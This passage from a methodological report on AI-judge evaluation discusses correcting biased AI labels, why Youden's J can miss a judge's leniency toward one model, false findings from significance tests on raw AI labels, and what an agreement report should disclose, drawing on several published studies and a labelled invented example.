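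In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows how wrong a shared correction can be with real judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates on a third of the questions and compared the models on the rest, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate.

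| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned difference method, separate labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

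The shared correction put the weaker model far ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value. The difference between the models' raw verdicts already had the wrong sign, and the correction multiplied it by 1 divided by each judge's J on Qwen's answers, or about 2.6 for one judge and 1.9 for the other. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave intervals too wide to use. The tuned difference method gave the right direction but overstated the lead. Since both judges' estimates relied on the same calibration questions, a single unrepresentative draw of questions could explain both overestimates.

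The cause was a difference in sensitivity. Both judges accepted about 75 percent of Gemma 3's correct answers but 98 or 99 percent of Qwen's. This does not look like self-preference, because Mistral Large is unrelated to either model, and Gemma 4 was harsher on the model from its own developer. Some of the rejections may also have been fair, since the answer key covers only the final choice, while the judges assessed the reasoning and could reject a correct answer that was poorly reasoned. A team that checked only whether the judge and the model were related would not have expected the problem.

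Raw verdicts can also give the right gap between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. It substantially overstated both models' accuracy, but by nearly the same amount, so the errors almost cancelled out.

### Why Youden's J can miss leniency

Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing. This would have worked in biology, where the judges' J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's, and the intervals for the differences excluded zero.

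On mathematics questions, the difference in J did not reveal the problem with sharing a correction. Its intervals included zero for both judges, and the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both estimates excluded zero. The tuned difference method put it behind by less than one point. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary for sharing a correction, but not as proof that sharing is safe.

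The invented study shows a more basic weakness of the check. It can miss a coder that is more lenient with one model, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, and leniency raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AI coder's sensitivity is 15 points higher on B's answers than on A's, and its specificity is 10 points lower, so most of the change cancels. J is 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B, a difference of 0.05 with an interval of about 0.22 either side, so the check doesn't reveal a problem.

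In the corrected rate, these two differences add up instead. Fiedler derives the bias that results from correcting one model with another's error rates. For A corrected with B's rates, it is

bias = [true rate × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − true rate) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's J

or (0.20 × −0.15 − 0.80 × 0.10) / 0.80 = −0.14. A's corrected rate would be about 6 percent instead of 20. Leniency towards one model is thus both hard to see in J and especially damaging to a shared correction, whereas comparing the AI coder's rate with the human rate for each model exposes it directly.

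### Significance tests on raw AI labels

Researchers often report good agreement between an AI coder and people, then run ordinary significance tests on the AI labels. In the invented study, such a test would give a p-value far below 0.001 for B's 11-point lead. The test accounts for chance variation among the 2,000 labels, but not for errors in them.

When the AI coder overstates one model's rate, coding more answers makes a false finding more likely, because the random error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Suppose the true rates are equal and the AI coder overstates model B's by 3 points, much less than could be detected with 100 human labels per model. A test on the raw labels would then show a significant difference in about one study in three with 1,000 answers per model, and in about 95 percent of studies with 5,000 per model.

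Arawjo gives an example with real data from 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six AI models scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with the human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would call substantial. But in a test on all the AI scores, the difference between topics was highly significant (p = 0.0002). The AI models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those about distance learning.

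After correction with the 120 human scores, the test showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, and the corrected test showed a significant difference in 5 percent of them, the false-alarm rate that the usual threshold allows. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that a well-validated set of AI judges can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

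In Arawjo's simulations of judges with built-in biases, higher agreement did not always mean fewer false findings. For graded scores, false findings were most common when measures such as weighted kappa were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error agrees well with people, but the low noise also makes a constant bias easier for a statistical test to detect. For yes/no codes, false findings became rarer as Cohen's kappa rose, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37 percent of the time. These rates depend on how much bias Arawjo built in, and the rate stayed at 5 percent for judges with no bias. A real study rarely has enough human labels to show that its coder is unbiased, so Arawjo recommends a correction however high the agreement.

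### When to report the human sample alone

A correction is not always worth the trouble. If people coded a random sample of the answers, the rate in that sample is already unbiased, and readers can understand it without knowing anything about the AI coder. Arawjo suggests aiming for an R² of at least 0.4, which for a yes/no code corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Below 0.2, the AI labels add so little that the human sample should be used by itself. Even at 0.4, the gain can be modest. With 30 human labels among 300 answers, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one from 47 human labels alone.

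Using the human sample alone is also safer when the team has tuned the AI coder's prompt on that sample. The human labels still give a fair estimate of the rate, provided the codebook has not changed, but the differences between human and AI labels in the sample no longer represent those in the other answers. If people have already coded most of the collection, the AI labels add little.

When the human sample is very small, neither correcting the AI rates nor using the human labels alone works well. Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per group, and Arawjo advises at least 30. Parikh cites both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning but says he does not yet apply them. He could hardly have applied them for each developer, because only OpenAI's models have at least 15 of his fifty human-coded transcripts. The human labels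 alone would be just as imprecise. A study this small can only report the AI rates as uncorrected estimates, next to the human counts for the same transcripts.

The invented team has 100 human labels per model and an R² of about 0.5, so the tuned difference method is worth using. The team would report 20 percent for each model, give or take about 6 points, and no detectable difference between them. All these corrections move the result towards the judgments of whoever supplied the human labels. The plain difference method would have produced corrected results 18 points apart for Afrasyab's two clinicians, depending on whose labels it used.

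## What a report of agreement should contain

In the invented study, model B is 11 points ahead in the uncorrected figures, but both models are at 20 percent in the corrected ones. Readers can judge which figures to believe only if the researchers publish the evidence behind the correction.

### The items, in the order a reader needs them

1. The AI coder's exact version, the dates it ran, its full instructions and its developer. Without these, nobody can repeat the coding or notice that the coder comes from a company whose model is under test. The researchers should also count the answers that received no usable label. Zhu's judge gave readable verdicts on only 180 of 210 answers. At one pass mark, it made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8 percent of those, but on only 79.5 percent of all 210 if a missing verdict counts as an error.

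2. The version of the codebook behind the published labels. Otherwise readers may credit those labels with agreement that the team measured using different definitions.

3. How the team drew the human sample, and whether anyone had used those answers to tune the AI coder's instructions. If some groups of answers had a higher chance of selection, the team should give the chance for each group. This stops readers from applying a figure from practised or specially chosen answers to the whole collection.

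4. Who coded the sample, whether they saw the AI's labels first, what ties they have to the developers, and how their labels became the reference. "Agreed with experts" can otherwise mean several things. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time.

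5. For each code, a table of how many answers both coders marked, only one of them marked, and neither marked. A single figure can hide which kind of disagreement occurred.

6. A chance-corrected coefficient with its interval. This prevents readers from mistaking many shared blanks for skill, or a figure from a small sample for a precise one.

7. Agreement between people on the same answers, using the same coefficient. Without it, readers may blame the AI coder for a vague codebook, or be impressed that it matches people who hardly match each other.

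8. For each model under study, the share of answers the AI coder marked beside the share people marked. This keeps leniency towards one model from passing as a difference between models.

9. The uncorrected and corrected results, with the name of the method. The uncorrected result alone leaves known errors in the headline, and the corrected one alone hides how much depends on a few human labels.

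10. The labels, with one row per answer giving each coder's label and the model that wrote the answer. If the answers are private, the team can still release the labels without the text. Readers then don't have to take the arithmetic on trust. In Parikh's appendix, for example, the text puts "held and cited itself" on seven of the fifty transcripts by AI majority, while both tables give eight. Anyone can settle the matter from his label files.

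### Why the table matters more than the coefficient

A reader can calculate kappa, alpha, AC1, PABAK, sensitivity and specificity from the four counts in the invented sample (35, 5, 16 and 144). Someone who distrusts a paper's choice of coefficient can therefore use another.

Raw agreement alone doesn't show how many matches were shared marks and how many were shared blanks. Agreement of 89.5 percent on 200 answers means 179 matches, but kappa could be as low as −0.06 if the two coders never marked the same answer, or as high as 0.79 if marks and blanks were about equally common.

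Even raw agreement and kappa together may not be enough. Li and colleagues cite a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and attribute the gap to one dominant category. The two figures imply an expected agreement of about 0.51, which could come from one dominant category among several or from two categories that the coders used equally often. The table would show which. A table that included ties would also have shown how far ties explain the gap that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench. Readers now have to work this out indirectly.

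With three coders, a table for each pair can leave unclear how many answers only the AI coder marked. In the invented sample, the three tables are compatible with any number from 9 to 14. Three coders and a yes/no code allow eight combinations of labels, so the team could publish the count of each combination for each model. Those 16 numbers would give every pairwise table as well as the number of answers only the AI coder marked.

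### Two reports on the invented study

The poor version is one sentence:

> Human reviewers agreed with the AI coder on 89.5% of a sample.

The figure is correct for the first person, but the second matched the AI coder on 87.5 percent. The sentence omits the sample size and the fact that 144 of the 179 matches were answers neither coder marked. Worst of all, a reader who had just seen B's 11-point lead would probably take the sentence as support for it.

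An adequate version takes about 150 words:

> An AI coder from model B's developer (release of 12 May 2026, run on 2 June) labelled 1,000 answers each from models A and B, using codebook version 2. Two people with no ties to either developer coded 200 held-out answers, 100 per model drawn at random, without seeing the AI's labels. The AI coder and the first person both marked 35 answers as admitting uncertainty and both left 144 unmarked. The AI coder alone marked 16 and the first person alone marked 5 (kappa 0.70, 95% interval 0.58 to 0.82). Kappa between the two people was 0.72. The AI coder's errors favoured B. It marked 31% of B's sampled answers and the first person marked 20%, while both marked 20% of A's. Across all 1,000 answers per model, the AI coder's uncorrected rates are 20% for A and 31% for B. After correction with the first person's labels, both rates are 20%, give or take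 6 points, with no detectable difference. The instructions, codebook and labels are public.

This covers a single code. A study with 17 codes would need to put most of the counts in a table, but the text should still give the direction of error for every code that supports a main claim.

### What published guidance asks for

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol for anyone about to deploy an AI judge:

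1. Report kappa or alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report how far the judge favours one position.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at a temperature of 0, with caching off, because a stored reply would make the runs agree automatically.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, covering both preferences and correctness.
5. If repeated runs agree above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

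The checks on position bias don't apply to a coder that labels answers one at a time. The limit of 0.10 is also generous, because DeepSeek V3.2 stayed under it while favouring one position in about 59 percent of its verdicts. A team with its own codebook would learn more from a human sample of its own answers than from the two public benchmarks.

Fiedler's seven-item list is closer to what the invented team needs, because it covers comparisons between models. Fiedler recommends that authors say whether their results are corrected, and that they treat estimating one model's rate and estimating the difference between two models as separate problems. They should also say whether the models share one set of human labels, how large that set is, and which sources of random variation the intervals cover. They should report sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, and for a comparison, the difference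 in J between the models. If these checks look bad, they should weaken the claim instead of picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

Zhu examines statistics that people borrow from educational testing and misread as measures of a judge. One, the dependability index, compares squared distances from a pass mark. Another, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result an answer deserves on a wider set of checklist items. At a pass mark of five items out of ten, Zhu's judge scored 0.60 on the first and 0.81 on the second. Error-free labels scored lower, at 0.54 and 0.78, so neither statistic measures the judge's accuracy, which was 0.93.

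To prevent such misreadings, Zhu recommends four lines in any disclosure:

- The number of checklist items, answers and questions, with how much the answers' scores vary and how closely the checklist items go together.
- Each coefficient beside its value on the correct labels.
- The dependability index under its own name, without comparing it to an accuracy.
- How often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each checklist item, with intervals that allow for answers sharing a question.

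The last line is the most useful. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can see which items to rewrite first.

| Item | Norman and colleagues | Fiedler | Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder's version, date and instructions | Temperature only | No | No |
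| Who supplied the human labels | No | No | No |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Separate rates for the two kinds of error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intervals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether errors differ between models under study | No | Yes | No |
| Whether results are corrected | No | Yes | No |
| Conflicts of interest | No | No | No |

All three reject the idea that a single agreement figure, not corrected for chance, is enough to describe a judge, but they would probably disagree about what should replace it. Norman and colleagues want kappa as the main figure, while Zhu warns that a reliability coefficient also reflects the material and needs a description of that material beside it. Publishing the full table of counts satisfies both, since it gives the base rate and everything needed to calculate kappa.

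None of the three recommends that authors disclose conflicts of interest. Following Fiedler's list would expose some of the effects of a conflict. If the invented team reported sensitivity and specificity for each model, readers would see the leniency towards B whatever its cause, although the difference in J alone would not reveal it. But error rates cannot show whether the authors chose a codebook or coder to serve their own interests, and readers can learn that only if they disclose it.

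The omission may come from how these papers tested their judges. Norman and colleagues used benchmarks that already had labels, Fiedler used an answer key, and Zhu wrote answers whose correct labels were known from the start. None had to recruit people to read new answers, so they had little reason to consider who those people would be or who would pay them.

### What healthcare studies report

Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used an AI judge. They used three kinds of figure to compare judges with experts.

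| Figure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with expert scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These counts don't give the share of studies that report each figure, because it is unclear whether the review included every study with such a figure. The raw figures and the kappas come from different sets of studies, so the 5-point gap between their medians doesn't measure how much correcting for chance lowers agreement. In the study that had both, the difference was 21 points.

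In the review, OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies. Only 18 studies combined several judgments, and 8 used what the review calls calibration, which includes swapping the order of answers and testing whether a judge favours its own answers. Other studies may have run such tests without being counted in this category, but checks for self-preference seem to be rare. The review also warns that a judge may miss errors that related models tend to make, so a reader needs to know who developed both the judge and the model it assesses.

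Li and colleagues say papers should report the judge model, prompt, validation data and common error patterns. They add that incomplete descriptions of prompts, human samples and reference standards may have made their own coding of the studies less certain. Poor reporting therefore also affects anyone who later tries to combine the results.

### Three evaluations checked against the list

OpenAI compared the HealthBench grader with physicians, who are a suitable reference for medical answers. But the grader is OpenAI's own model, so the most important item to report is whether it is too lenient or too strict with each developer's models. An average over all answers can't show this. Readers need to see how often the grader accepted answers from OpenAI's models and from others, beside how often physicians accepted the same answers. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more lenient towards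 its own HealthBench answers than a panel of AI judges was, but physicians' labels would be a better test.

Agreement between the physicians also matters, because if they differed as much as Afrasyab's two clinicians did, a grader could match one closely and still be 18 points from the other.

Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of political even-handedness, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, does well on the first item because Anthropic named the grader and released the method. A report should not give only the correlation between Claude's ratings and GPT-5's, because that figure can't rule out that the grader adds a constant bonus to Claude's answers. Readers also need each model's average rating from Claude next to its average from independent people who read the same answers.

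Parikh's paper comes closest to reporting everything on the list. He names all six AI coders, identifies the frozen version of the codebook, and gives kappa for each code and each person, with intervals where the code is common enough. For the six codes that differ by developer, he reports each developer's counts from the AI majority alongside those from all three people. He also discloses Claude's part in the work and releases the labels.

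The paper itself leaves out some items. It names the AI coders without their release dates. Parikh says the fifty transcripts were held out but doesn't explain how he chose them, so readers can't tell how well they represent the rest. He reports overall agreement among the three people but gives separate figures for only two codes, so it's hard to see where a low kappa with the AI reflects disagreement among people. He deliberately omits raw agreement, citing Norman and colleagues, and prints no table of agreements and disagreements. Readers can work out the missing agreement figures from the label files, but few will. He acknowledges that the rates for each model are uncorrected and warns that tests on them could find false differences if the coders' errors varied by developer.

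Parikh also states that he set no reliability threshold in advance. He did fix other rules before scoring the second set of scenes, such as setting aside any code that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the relevant conversations. Without a reliability threshold, an author can decide after seeing the figures that a weak code is good enough. Parikh limits this risk by reporting all 17 codes and calling "held and cited itself" the least reliable of the codes that differ by developer.

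A threshold would have changed which of his claims stood. The code "held and cited itself" had a kappa of 0.54 against his adjudicated labels, below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. The other codes behind his claims about developers had kappas of 0.80 to 0.87 and would have passed. But "held and warned" would also have failed against the labels that two of the three people gave before adjudication. A team that sets a threshold should therefore state which labels it will apply to.
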